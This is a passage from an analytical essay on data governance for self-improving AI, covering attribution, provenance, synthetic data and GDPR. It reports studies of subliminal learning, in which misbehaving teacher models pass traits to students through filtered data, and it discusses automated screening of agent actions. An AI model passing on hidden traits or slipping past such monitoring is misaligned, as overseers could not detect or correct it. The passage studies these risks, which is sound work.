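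Neither set of figures measures how much faster research is going. Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, though it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Research output wouldn't rise as much as that, because coding is only part of the job. Still, every standard economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, provided that each line of code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was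 low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Hatta's argument depends most on who makes the decisions. Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement strictly, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says, "We are not there yet." In the study with the group of agents, the agents designed every experiment themselves, but people still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. In about a week, two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap between a weak result and the best possible one. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of computing, but their result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

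OpenAI likewise says that people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes the company as saying that "humans are still central to AI development". As long as that is true, the assumption that someone is accountable for the data holds reasonably well, even at the companies where AI does the most work.

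The assumption that somebody knows what the data is may hold up less well, though the published figures aren't enough to tell. OpenAI sorts its agents' work using a scheme from Epoch AI in which one category, "Build", covers both code and datasets. A high score there could mean that agents write software while engineers pick every dataset, or that agents pick the datasets too. A data regulator would want to know what share of the training data a model chose or wrote, which neither headline figure measures.

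Hatta worries that machines will act too fast for people to oversee. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. It screened every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000, which is over 21,000 blocked actions out of more than a billion decisions that month. No team of people could have checked a billion decisions, so the oversight must have been largely automatic. These figures show that screening can keep up with agents at this scale, but not how many harmful actions it missed or whether it would catch an agent that took data it shouldn't have.

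Anthropic describes one possible future in which AI development is substantially automated but people continue to set research directions and judge results. A company could then still state a purpose and accept responsibility, though its staff might know very little about individual datasets. Hatta's argument is much stronger if people also stop setting directions. That may happen, and the recent trend is fast, but according to the 2026 figures it hasn't happened.

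### The case for existing data rules

Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024) come close to the opposite conclusion in *Data-Centric AI Governance*. They argue that policymakers have focused too much on models and should pay more attention to data, partly because many data laws already exist. Rules on personal information, classified documents and child sexual abuse material cover much of what people most fear a model will produce. They write that regulators can apply these rules "without the need for new regulatory frameworks".

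This is worth taking seriously because such laws apply to information regardless of how intelligent its handler is. A patient's file is confidential whether a clerk, a spreadsheet or an AGI copies it. Gupta and colleagues also define data broadly, as any information a model is exposed to in training or in use. That would cover files an agent found for itself and examples that an earlier model wrote. They don't require a person to inspect each item. They accept that human review of billions of data points is impossible and expect automated filters, including other models, to apply criteria that people have set. On this view, "people decide what to collect" could become "people decide what the system may collect", and much of the existing law would still apply.

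Gupta and colleagues mainly offer evidence that rules based on models are weak. Some laws single out powerful models by their number of parameters or the computation used to train them. The paper compares two models on a standard test of dividing images into regions, where one with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 and one with 3 billion scored 73.4. It also shows that image classifiers became more accurate within a year while needing 42% less computation. These comparisons support the claim that size is a poor proxy for ability, but they don't test whether existing data laws work on powerful models, which is the claim that matters here.

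The paper itself identifies a weak point in that claim. Gupta and colleagues distinguish retrieval, in which a model returns something it was given, from derivation, in which it combines separate pieces of information into something new. Their example is a system that reads introductory physics and chemistry textbooks and works out how to build a toy rocket. Keeping a person's social security number out of the training data makes a model very unlikely to produce it. But a more capable model might work out a patient's diagnosis from appointment times and prescriptions, none of which looks sensitive alone. Data laws may still apply to the diagnosis once the model has produced it, but checking the inputs, which Gupta and colleagues see as the main advantage of governing data, wouldn't have prevented it. Since derivation is close to what people mean by intelligence, this problem should grow as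 systems become more general.

They also make an exception for AGI, but they don't mean the kind that Hatta describes. Their analysis assumes that powerful models cannot reason without memorising some data. They suggest that a model that could reason about anything new without having learned from data might count as "artificial general intelligence", and that their proposals would then need another look. Hatta's AGI, by contrast, constantly gathers and makes data. A self-improving system that learned from enormous amounts of data would still fall within the paper's assumptions, so the exception gives Hatta less support than it seems to.

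Gupta and colleagues disagree with Hatta less than the slogans suggest. They state that no new frameworks are necessary, but they also recommend "expanding and modifying" existing policies to account for powerful models. That would mean rewriting those policies, though the recommendation leaves open how much.

### From stored records to a loop

Darapaneni and colleagues think a great deal would have to change. They say generative and agentic systems do not fit the traditional governance of stored records for four reasons. These systems produce information that nobody collected, can answer the same question differently each time, carry information from one task to the next, and can turn their output into actions whose results come back as new data.

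To describe what needs governing, Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish seven states of information. The hospital case has an example of each:

- collected: the patient files that the hospitals supply;
- retrieved: the files that the research system pulls up for a particular study;
- transformed: those files after the developer has cleaned and merged them;
- inferred: the system's conclusion that a patient probably has a rare disease, which no doctor recorded;
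- generated: the synthetic cases;
- remembered: the notes that the system keeps about which files were useful;
- acted upon: the conclusion about rare diseases, once the system uses it to decide which registries its agents should copy.

The states form a loop, which the book writes as D<sub>t</sub> → AI<sub>t</sub> → A<sub>t</sub> → D<sub>t+1</sub>. At time t the system has some data (D<sub>t</sub>), processes it (AI<sub>t</sub>) and takes an action (A<sub>t</sub>), whose consequences become part of the data for the next round (D<sub>t+1</sub>). In the hospital case, D<sub>t</sub> is the patient files. The system studies them, writes synthetic cases and sends out agents, so D<sub>t+1</sub> also contains the synthetic cases and whatever the agents copied. A rule that covered only the original files would miss everything added since, and the share it missed would grow with each round.

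Darapaneni and colleagues divide the loop into eight layers, from source data through memory, reasoning and tools to feedback, and place traditional governance in the first layer. They want controls in the other layers too, including limits on what an agent may do with data once it has access.

This could create an unmanageable number of duties, because a system may generate millions of outputs a day, most of which never matter. The paper proposes that different duties begin at different moments. Copyright and defamation law can apply as soon as the system creates something, whereas accountability matters most when someone or something acts on it. The paper leaves the exact boundaries as an open research question. If they stay vague, the paper's definition of data governance could have the same problem as the very broad official definitions, since nearly anything a computer does involves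 information it has inferred or generated.

This diagnosis is more convincing than Hatta's because it doesn't depend on a forecast. Each of the seven states exists in products sold today. Darapaneni and colleagues also keep the traditional core of decision rights and accountability, which Hatta gives no strong reason to abandon.

Hatta does raise a problem that the loop handles poorly. Darapaneni and colleagues based their layers on the architecture of current systems, and they describe the result as their own synthesis, not an established standard. A self-improving system might change that architecture. If its successor had no separate memory, for example, and stored everything it learned in its parameters, a control that inspected the memory would no longer work. The developer could redesign the control for each version, but only if people understood each new version before it began to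 build the next one.

### The objection that it is too early

Hatta, citing a 2020 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, reports that some scholars consider it premature to regulate technologies that don't exist and may never exist. Hatta replies that many experts expect self-improving or self-replicating systems in the foreseeable future, but doesn't name any of these experts.

The objection deserves a better reply, because early rules have drawbacks. Lawmakers who can't examine a technology have to guess which of its features will matter. The thresholds that Gupta and colleagues criticise, for example, were meant to identify dangerous models but rely on a measure that engineers keep making less informative. Lawmakers could make the same mistake on a larger scale with AGI. If they had followed Hatta's definition, they might have written rules for systems that copy themselves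 across borders and overlooked ordinary agents that companies send to collect data from abroad. Bad rules can also be hard to remove once companies have built their procedures around them.

But waiting has become riskier. The EU's postponed data-quality rules for high-risk systems will start to apply more than three years after it adopted the AI Act, whereas Claude's estimated share in leading Anthropic's research rose sharply within months. If legislators began work only when a company announced a fully self-improving system, several generations of that system might appear before they passed a law.

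The objection is therefore strong only against some proposals. Detailed rules on which country's law governs a self-copying AGI would rest almost entirely on speculation, so it's reasonable to leave them for later. But people can't always create records afterwards. If the hospitals' developer doesn't log which files its research system had open when it wrote each synthetic case, nobody may be able to reconstruct that information after the successor has finished training. A duty to keep such a log would be useful now, even if AGI never arrived.

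## Tracing what a system learned from when it makes its own training data

If the hospitals' developer logs which patient files its research system had open when it wrote each synthetic case, a hospital could find out where a case came from. It still couldn't find out whether the case affected the successor, because a model can train on an example and learn almost nothing from it. People use "provenance" for both a case's origin and its effect, although the methods for tracing them have little in common.

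### Where data came from and what it caused

Record provenance is documentation of where a data item came from, on what terms, and what was done to it afterwards. Causal provenance is a finding about which data items produced a particular behaviour in a trained model. Researchers estimate it using training-data attribution methods.

Data governance needs both records of where data came from and attribution of its effects on the model. In *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025) distinguish samples that violate a legal or ethical principle simply by being in a dataset from samples that make a model behave badly. A stolen medical file is a violation even if the model learns nothing from it, so a good record is enough to identify the problem. Vaccine disinformation may have a spotless record, but it matters because of its effect on the model. Usefulness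 does not excuse a bad record either. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) want developers to rely on attribution much more, but they still write in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that contribution "never confers permission to train on contested data".

A chatbot's citations provide neither kind of provenance. The linked web page supports the answer, but the model may have learned the fact somewhere else.

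Developers establish record provenance as they collect data, by noting each item's source, date and licence and computing a checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. They add an entry each time they filter, merge or relabel the item. For agents, Darapaneni and colleagues propose extending the record beyond the data to cover retrieval, inference, the agent's decision, its action and the effects. Each handover from one agent to another would get its own entry. Keeping these records doesn't require understanding how models learn, but someone has to make each entry when the step happens. A checksum can show that a file hasn't changed since the developer wrote the entry, but it can't show that the entry was true.

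### Audits of public datasets

Records of training data were poor well before models wrote much of it. In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a project of machine-learning researchers and lawyers, published an audit that traced more than 1,800 text datasets, mostly collections for fine-tuning. The audit found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets and had an error rate above 50% on licences.

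A second audit by the same group, from late 2024, covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, yet more than 80% of the source content carried restrictions on commercial use. Restrictions were evidently lost as people built one dataset from another.

These figures describe public collections from two or three years ago, and commercial developers' private records may be better or worse. The auditors traced sources largely by hand, and Reuel and colleagues point out that extending the work to more datasets takes a lot of resources. Some of the tracing could be automated, but software can't recover a licence that nobody wrote down.

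### The influence function

Attributing a model's behavior to a training example starts with asking how the model would behave if it had never seen that example. The direct way to find out is to remove the example and train the model again, but doing this for every document in a dataset of several hundred million would take several hundred million training runs.

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the answer from a single trained model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to modern machine learning. Their formula concerns the loss, a number that measures how wrong a model's prediction is. It gives the effect on the loss at a test case of putting slightly more weight on a training example z:

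I(z, z<sub>test</sub>) = −∇L(z<sub>test</sub>)<sup>T</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> ∇L(z)

- ∇L(z) is the gradient at z. It lists how much the loss on z would rise if each of the model's parameters increased slightly. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, so this term describes the push that z gives them.
- H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measures how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves as the parameters move. Its inverse, H<sup>−1</sup>, gives z more influence where the curve is shallow, because the parameters can move a long way there without making the model much worse on everything else.
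- ∇L(z<sub>test</sub>) is the gradient at the test case, which shows how that movement would change the loss there. The T turns the list on its side so that the multiplication produces a single number.
- The minus sign reflects the fact that training moves parameters down the gradient.

If a model has only one parameter, and the test gradient is 2, the curvature is 4 and the gradient at z is −1, then the influence of z is −2 × ¼ × (−1) = 0.5. Because the influence is positive, more weight on z would increase the test loss. Removing z from a set of 1,000 examples amounts to changing its weight by −1/1,000, so the formula predicts that the test loss would fall by 0.0005. If the curvature were 40, the effect would be a tenth as large.

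A large language model has billions of parameters, so its Hessian would have billions of rows and columns, and nobody can invert a matrix of that size. Practical methods use approximations, such as splitting the Hessian into blocks or compressing the gradients first.

The formula also assumes that the loss curves upwards in every direction and that training has reached the lowest point. Koh and Liang tested it on a simple model for recognising handwritten digits that met these conditions, and its predictions closely matched the results of retraining. Language models generally meet neither condition. Even a perfect calculation would measure the effect of only one example at a time. If a thousand web pages repeat the same claim, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though the model learned the claim from them collectively.

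### How well attribution works on large models

Researchers can now run attribution over an entire pretraining dataset. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched all 160 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of an 8-billion-parameter model's training text for the examples that most influenced its factual answers. To check the results, they trained the finished model for one more step on each top-ranked example and measured how much more likely it became to give the answer. By this measure, their method found more influential examples than BM25, a long-established way of ranking documents by the words they share with a query.

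BM25 was nevertheless better at finding passages that stated the fact. Many of the influential examples worked less directly, such as by strengthening the model's priors about common names. This complicates using attribution to pay or credit authors, because the person who reported a fact may not be the person whose text had the most effect. The two rankings became more similar as models and datasets grew, which suggests that results from small models may overstate this problem.

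Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (*Under the Influence*, 2026) tested attribution in a setting where they knew much more about the right answer. They removed the sentences that connected particular pairs of things, such as Warsaw and Poland, and trained a second model on what remained. They then examined facts the first model had learned and the second had not. Of the ten sentences attribution ranked highest for each fact, at most 35% on average mentioned both halves of the fact. For the version trained on Wikipedia, the figure was no more than 26%, and most of the top sentences mentioned only one half. The methods did much better on some grammatical patterns, reaching 86% on one.

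The same experiment shows why even a perfect method might not trace a fact to a single source. Removing the supporting sentences lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy on such facts only from 20.5% to about 17%. The second model could still learn or guess many of the answers from other text. The experiment used small models and one architecture, so its results may not carry over to the largest systems. Sindlinger and colleagues nonetheless warn that attribution errors could lead to unfair compensation and "unwarranted blame".

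Another way to test attribution is to compare its predictions with the results of retraining. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, briefly trained three models on 512 short passages, then repeated the training 50 times, leaving out one passage each time. They measured how well attribution ranked the passages by their true effect, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

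| Model | Parameters | Best method | Cheaper version | Time for 64 queries, cheaper version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 0.845 | 0.762 | 28 seconds |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | ran out of memory | 0.639 | 103 seconds |
| OLMo-3 | 7 billion | ran out of memory | 0.633 | 170 seconds |

A score of 0.633 is good enough for choosing which passages to examine more closely. It would be weak evidence in a dispute over who should pay for a harmful answer, particularly since the test used 512 passages and a real dataset may contain billions.

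Cost is becoming less of an obstacle. On four H200 chips, Liu and colleagues processed about six sequences of 512 tokens a second for a model with 110 billion parameters. At that speed, one pass over the 160 billion tokens in the study by Chang and colleagues would take about 20 months. If the work divides evenly among chips, 4,000 of them would finish in under a day, or in about two months for a dataset a hundred times larger. A leading developer could afford that occasionally, but a small company or an underfunded regulator probably couldn't. Attribution at scale also requires "significant engineering effort", according to the paper by Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) on *Bergson*, a free attribution library.

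Even with a correct ranking, a developer may not know what to do. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data. Matlin and colleagues discuss a 2025 experiment by Coalson and colleagues, who used attribution to find the documents that made a small model toxic. Removing the worst 10% of documents cut toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half cut it by 33%, but the model became noticeably worse at language.

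Coalson and colleagues had much more success when they looked at individual tokens. By penalising about 2% of the tokens during training, they cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level. So the toxicity came from scattered words and phrases, often inside otherwise harmless documents. This is a problem for governance, because licences, consent forms and deletion requests apply to whole documents or datasets.

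### What synthetic data does to the records

Learning anything about the people or documents behind a synthetic example requires tracing it back through the material available to the model that wrote it, the data that trained that model, and perhaps an earlier model that wrote some of that data. Information can be lost at each step.

Suppose each generation of models fully documents 90% of the items it produces, and gaps occur independently. If each item descends from only one item in the previous generation, 81% of items (0.9 × 0.9) have a complete chain of records after two generations, and about 59% (0.9<sup>5</sup>) do after five. If each item instead draws on two, a fifth-generation item has a family tree of 31 items, including itself, and all 31 must be fully documented for the chain to be complete.

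| Share of items each generation documents | Complete after five generations, one parent each | Complete after five generations, two parents each |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 4% |
| 99% | 95% | 73% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 97% |

Gaps in real records would probably cluster. If every undocumented item descended from the same careless web scrape, nearly 90% of chains might still be traceable. Even so, the arithmetic shows that record-keeping that seems adequate for one dataset can be far too incomplete for a long series of them. Automatic logging, which could plausibly reach 99.9%, would fix most of the problem. If logging is required, an AI system that generates its own data is easier to log than a person who copies files by hand.

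A synthetic example may be influenced by everything the model that generated it was trained on, so no entry could list all its sources. A practical record has to treat the model as one source and point to a separate file describing how the developer trained it. The example's own entry then only has to cover the instructions and open files the model had when it wrote the example.

Poor records matter partly because synthetic data can change a model in unintended ways. *Opportunities and Challenges of Frontier Data Governance with Synthetic Data* (Thakur and Hausenloy, 2025) lists spontaneous biases and "value drift" among the risks.

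The best-known risk is model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2023 that when each model in a series trains mainly on the previous model's output, unusual cases disappear first and the output gradually becomes narrower. In the hospital example, rare diseases would be among the first to disappear. Later work made collapse look much less inevitable. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in 2024 that the damage came largely from replacing the original data. When each generation's output was added to a collection that kept the real data, errors stayed within a limit. Keeping the real data requires knowing which items are real, and a developer whose agents copy unlabelled text from the web may not know.

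### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Training data can also pass on a trait that no reader would find in it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in July 2025. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They then filtered its output and fine-tuned a "student", a second copy of the same original model, on the numbers. The student never saw the instruction about owls. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) gives the main result as a rise of 48 percentage points in how often the student chose owls as its favourite animal.

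Cloud and colleagues found similar results with code and worked mathematical solutions. They also fine-tuned teachers to behave badly in general. Students picked up the bad behaviour from these teachers' number sequences, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

This probably happens because the teacher and student share their starting parameters. An instruction to love owls slightly changes everything the teacher produces, including its choice of digits. When the student is trained to reproduce those digits, the easiest adjustment may also make it more like the teacher in other respects. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this mathematically for a sufficiently small training step. Schrodi and colleagues later traced the effect to places where a teacher with the preference would choose a different token from one without it. Hiding those tokens during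 training eliminated the effect.

In March 2026, Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences, which are more typical training data than lists of numbers. They gave the teacher 1,000 sentences about topics such as microscopes and software updates and told it to paraphrase them without changing the meaning. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1. They also removed paraphrases containing words connected with the animal. A different model rechecked a sample of the paraphrases that had passed and rejected only about 2%.

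The student then trained on 10,000 of the surviving paraphrases. A student whose teacher favoured dolphins preferred them 19.1 percentage points more often than a student whose teacher had no favourite animal. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles and under 3 points for elephants and wolves. The result for owls was not statistically significant.

Gisler and colleagues then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase insults about dolphins, including one that called them "vicious bullies". The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. A student trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults showed no significant change, so frequent mention of dolphins can't explain the result. The study tested only one small model and a harmless preference, and no humans systematically checked the paraphrases. The result is still strong evidence that a careful reader could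 approve every sentence in a dataset and miss what a model would learn from it.

### Whether the effect depends on the training method

Nief, Fu and colleagues argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026) that subliminal learning is much less general than it looked. LoRA is a method of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additions. A setting called the rank determines how complex a change these additions can make to the model.

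In experiments with Qwen2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks. A preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8, and preferences for eagles, owls and wolves at rank 64. The effect faded at very low or high ranks and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the parameters. They found no effect in Llama 3.1, another open model.

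The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. One student was trained with Qwen's default prompt. It gave wolves as its favourite animal about 50% of the time with that prompt, but about 13% of the time with an empty prompt. Its rate before training was 9%.

These results are good evidence that developers can avoid the effect in some models, but they don't rule it out in others. The effect has been strongest and most consistent in OpenAI's models, fine-tuned through its commercial service. OpenAI doesn't disclose which method the service uses, so Nief and colleagues couldn't test whether their explanation applies there. The mathematical result doesn't depend on LoRA, but it concerns only the direction in which the student moves, not how far. An effect might therefore exist under full fine-tuning but be too weak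 to detect.

Dependence on the prompt also offers limited reassurance. Companies often train and deploy a model with the same standing instructions, so the prompts may normally match. The wolf student named wolves nearly 98% of the time when both training and testing used a ChatGPT prompt.

A successor that a developer trains from scratch, however, wouldn't share the old model's starting parameters, and training would adjust all of its own. Evidence of transfer between unrelated models is mixed. Draganov and colleagues found some in 2025, but their data still contained associations with the trait that a better filter might have caught. Subliminal learning currently looks like a real hazard when a developer uses one version of a model to fine-tune another, but an unproven one when the developer builds a new model.

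### Checking the author as well as the text

Subliminal learning weakens a common safeguard, which is filtering synthetic data for errors, private details and harmful content. Developers should keep filtering because it catches a great deal, but a filter that checks only the text can't be relied on to catch a trait that the text doesn't express. Human review wouldn't help much either.

It also makes good records more valuable. Gisler and colleagues suggest that tracking the data's provenance and testing the model that produced it may still work. A provenance record would be much like a batch number on medicine. A pharmacist can't see contamination in a tablet, but if a batch turns out to be faulty, the number shows which boxes to withdraw. Likewise, a developer who discovers that an old model had a dangerous behavior can use the record to find every example the model wrote, however harmless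 each one looks.

For this to work, the developer has to record the system prompt and any fine-tuning history along with the model's name and version. The owl-loving teacher was the ordinary model with an additional instruction, so a log of only the version number wouldn't have distinguished its output from the ordinary model's. California's disclosure law doesn't require any of this.

Such a record identifies which model wrote the data, but someone still has to test that model for the relevant fault, and nobody can test for every possible fault. The record doesn't cover text that agents copy from the web, which an unknown model may have written. Outsiders would also have to trust the developer's log unless there were some way to prove which data a model had trained on.

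### Following a fault back to the hospital records

Suppose a doctor notices that the successor underestimates the danger of a heart drug for people with a rare kidney disease. The hospitals want to know whether their patients' records caused the error.

The developer could first use attribution to rank the synthetic cases by their influence on the mistaken advice. If the methods perform as they did in the controlled tests, many of the top cases will mention only the drug or only the disease. The developer would therefore need to check the ranking by repeating part of the training without the suspect cases and seeing whether the advice improved.

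Tracing a synthetic case back to a patient's file requires a different method. The research system read the files while it worked but didn't train on them, so an influence function over its training data couldn't measure their effect. With a log, the developer would know which files were open when the system wrote the case. The developer could then ask the system to write the case again without one of those files and compare the results, repeating this several times because the system's answers vary.

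The fault might also lie in the research system rather than in any of the cases. If that system tended to play down the drug's risks, and the developer had built the successor by fine-tuning a copy of the same model, the successor might have picked up the tendency even from cases about broken wrists. Ranking individual cases could then lead the hospitals to blame the wrong records. A quicker check would be to ask the research system about the drug directly, if the developer had kept the old version and its instructions.

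Complete tracing would have a drawback for the patients too, because it would create a new set of sensitive records. For every synthetic case, the log would show which patients' details the system had consulted and when. Identifying a person from the log would still require the hospitals' key, but the developer would have to keep the log for as long as the successor, or anything trained on its output, remained in use.

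## Consent and purpose when a system can use any data for anything

The hospitals' developer would need a lawful reason to keep a log of whose files its system had read, just as it would to hold the files themselves. European law also requires it to say what the data is for. A company building a general system can usually find a lawful reason, but it has much more trouble naming a purpose narrow enough to rule out some uses.

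### The four rules

Under the GDPR, an organisation may process personal data only if it has one of six legal bases. Consent and legitimate interest matter most for AI training.

Consent is a person's freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous agreement to the use of their data. They must know who will use it and why, and they can withdraw their agreement later. A patient who lets a hospital use her records to "improve services" hasn't consented to their use in training a chatbot.

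Legitimate interest allows a controller to process personal data without asking for consent. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, completed its guidance on this legal basis in November 2026. *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) requires the controller to have a lawful and clearly stated interest, to need the personal data to pursue it, and to check that the rights of the people concerned don't outweigh it. The controller must document this assessment before it starts processing.

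Purpose limitation and data minimisation apply whichever legal basis the controller chooses. The purposes must be "specified, explicit and legitimate", and later scientific research counts as compatible with them if the controller applies certain safeguards.

### Why minimisation might exclude almost nothing

The case against applying these rules to a general learner is short:

1. Data minimisation compares data with a purpose.
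2. The purpose of training a general learner is general ability.
3. Almost any data can improve general ability.
4. So minimisation excludes almost nothing.

People made a similar argument before large language models existed. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), an overview of the law, recalls that many big-data enthusiasts wanted to abolish purpose limitation as outdated. Legislators kept it, and data minimisation still forbids companies from collecting as much personal data as possible in case it proves useful later. This prohibition is harder to apply to a general learner, because its developer doesn't have to speculate about future uses when recipes, court judgments and family quarrels on a forum can all help a model predict text now.

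The GDPR permits only data that is necessary, and data can be useful without being necessary. A model may need many accounts of bereavement to write well about grief. It probably doesn't need the mourners' real names, and if it performs as well without them, the names aren't necessary. *SoK: Data Minimization in Machine Learning* (2025) points out that some established techniques minimise data without anyone describing them that way. In active learning, for example, the training procedure selects the examples that would teach the model most, so the model can learn from fewer.

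The necessity test works best for common material. No developer needs one particular person's account of a broken wrist, because there are thousands of others. But if a disease has only forty known patients, each file may contain something that no other file does, so a developer may need them all. The test therefore gives these patients the least protection, even though they are also the easiest to identify.

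The argument's conclusion is therefore too strong, but a weaker version holds. Minimisation can still remove identifying details and surplus copies from a general learner's data, though it can't exclude a whole subject, because every subject is relevant to a general learner. A lender building a credit-scoring model, by contrast, has no legitimate need for psychiatric notes, so minimisation excludes them.

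### Whether "general ability" is a lawful purpose

Defenders of the current rules can reject the second premise by arguing that "general ability" isn't a specified purpose, so a developer that states nothing more specific is already breaking the law. France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, has taken roughly this position. In its guidance on developing AI, it accepts a general-purpose system if the developer states both the type of system and the functions it could feasibly perform. A developer could therefore describe its system as "a language model that answers questions, translates and summarises", but not just as "a generative AI model".

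That rule is sensible for a product with a dozen functions. For an AGI, an accurate list would cover most of what people do with their minds, so it would exclude as little data as the phrase "general ability" does. Regulators would then have to choose between forbidding developers to train such a system on personal data and accepting a stated purpose that doesn't limit which data they use. Under the CNIL's approach, regulators can postpone this choice for current models, because developers can still say something informative about them.

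Another reply is that the purpose can be set when someone deploys the model. A bank that uses a general model to answer mortgage questions has a narrow purpose and can limit the data the model can access to fit it. Software can enforce part of this. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026) describes systems that label data with the person it concerns and the purposes that person agreed to, then check each attempt to access it. These checks don't depend on how intelligent the model is, so they should also work for more capable models.

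The bank's narrow purpose protects only data that the system looks up. It does not protect someone whose forum posts helped to train the bank's model, because the training has already happened. Regulators could judge training and use separately, and judge training only by whether it harms people in its own right, for instance by making the model repeat their details. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) leaves room for this, because it states that whether development and deployment have separate purposes depends on the case.

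Separating them is fair to developers and matches how most models work today, but it moves almost all the protection to the point of use and leaves collection nearly unrestricted. It also requires training to end at some point. A system with the kind of long-term memory that Hendrycks and colleagues expect of an AGI would learn from a mortgage customer during the conversation, so the bank's narrow purpose and the developer's general one would both apply to the customer's words.

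### What regulators have done so far

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. Among other problems, it saw no legal basis for the mass collection of personal data to train the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy and restored it about a month later with fuller privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to training on their data. The Garante told OpenAI that it could rely on consent or legitimate interest, but not on its contract with users. It didn't require the company to narrow the model's purpose.

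In its 2024 opinion, requested by Ireland's authority, the EDPB took a similar approach for the whole EU. It confirmed that a developer can rely on legitimate interest if the interest is precise, real and not speculative. Its example, developing a conversational agent to assist users, is broad. Most of the scrutiny comes in the later steps, where authorities should ask whether the developer had a less intrusive option and whether people could reasonably expect the use. The EDPB says those expectations depend on factors such as whether the data was public, whether people know it is online, and what else the model might do.

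The EDPB's opinion did not settle whether training is compatible with the purpose for which someone first shared the data. Mondaq's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development* lists this subject among those outside the opinion's scope. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) cover purpose limitation in one paragraph and refer readers back to the opinion.

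The draft is far more specific about what to leave out. Before collecting data, developers should consider synthetic data, set precise criteria, filter out certain categories of data, and avoid websites that typically contain those categories or clearly oppose scraping. After collection, they should filter again and, where feasible, anonymise or pseudonymise what remains. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* adds that the EDPB considers consent generally unworkable for scraping at scale, which leaves legitimate interest as the main option.

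Regulators have, in effect, stopped relying on purpose to limit data collection and started listing exclusions instead. These lists look like the most durable part of the law on AI training. An instruction to skip children's websites excludes the same pages whether the developer is building a translation tool or an AGI. But somebody has to think of each exclusion beforehand, whereas purpose limitation, when it works, covers uses that nobody foresaw.

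### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon amend the GDPR to explicitly let developers use personal data to build and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest. The European Commission proposed this amendment, Article 88c, in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law.

In April 2026 the member states opposed the proposed article, and Agence Europe presented the result as final in its headline, *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Five weeks later, Tar and Newman (2026) of the news service MLex reported that similar wording had returned in a new compromise text. On 21 October the Council, which represents the member states, adopted it as Article 88bis of its negotiating position.

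*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that under the Council's version, developers would not need consent, but people would keep the right to object, and the balancing test would remain because it is part of legitimate interest. Health records and other sensitive data could appear in training data only incidentally. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

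The privacy group noyb reads the same article differently. Its founder, Max Schrems, argues in *AI: EU Member States approve "digital expropriation"* (2026) that AI companies' profits would "typically trump" people's right to privacy. The group thinks the article assumes that a company's interest prevails, even over people who were never its customers and for data they entered decades ago. It says the right to object is not a new safeguard, because that right would apply anyway.

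If courts keep a real balancing test, noyb's reading is exaggerated, and the article would mostly confirm what developers already do. But the article could still weaken the argument that a vague purpose is unlawful, because a developer has less reason to explain what its AI is for once the law lists AI development as an acceptable interest. Latvia objected in comments to the Council of the EU that the GDPR is supposed to be technology-neutral, which an exception for one technology undermines. This objection gets stronger as AI becomes more general, because an exception for AI might eventually cover most data processing.

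None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to agree on its own position in February 2027, after which the institutions will negotiate. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Parliament's political groups still disagreed strongly in October.

### Opting out by machine

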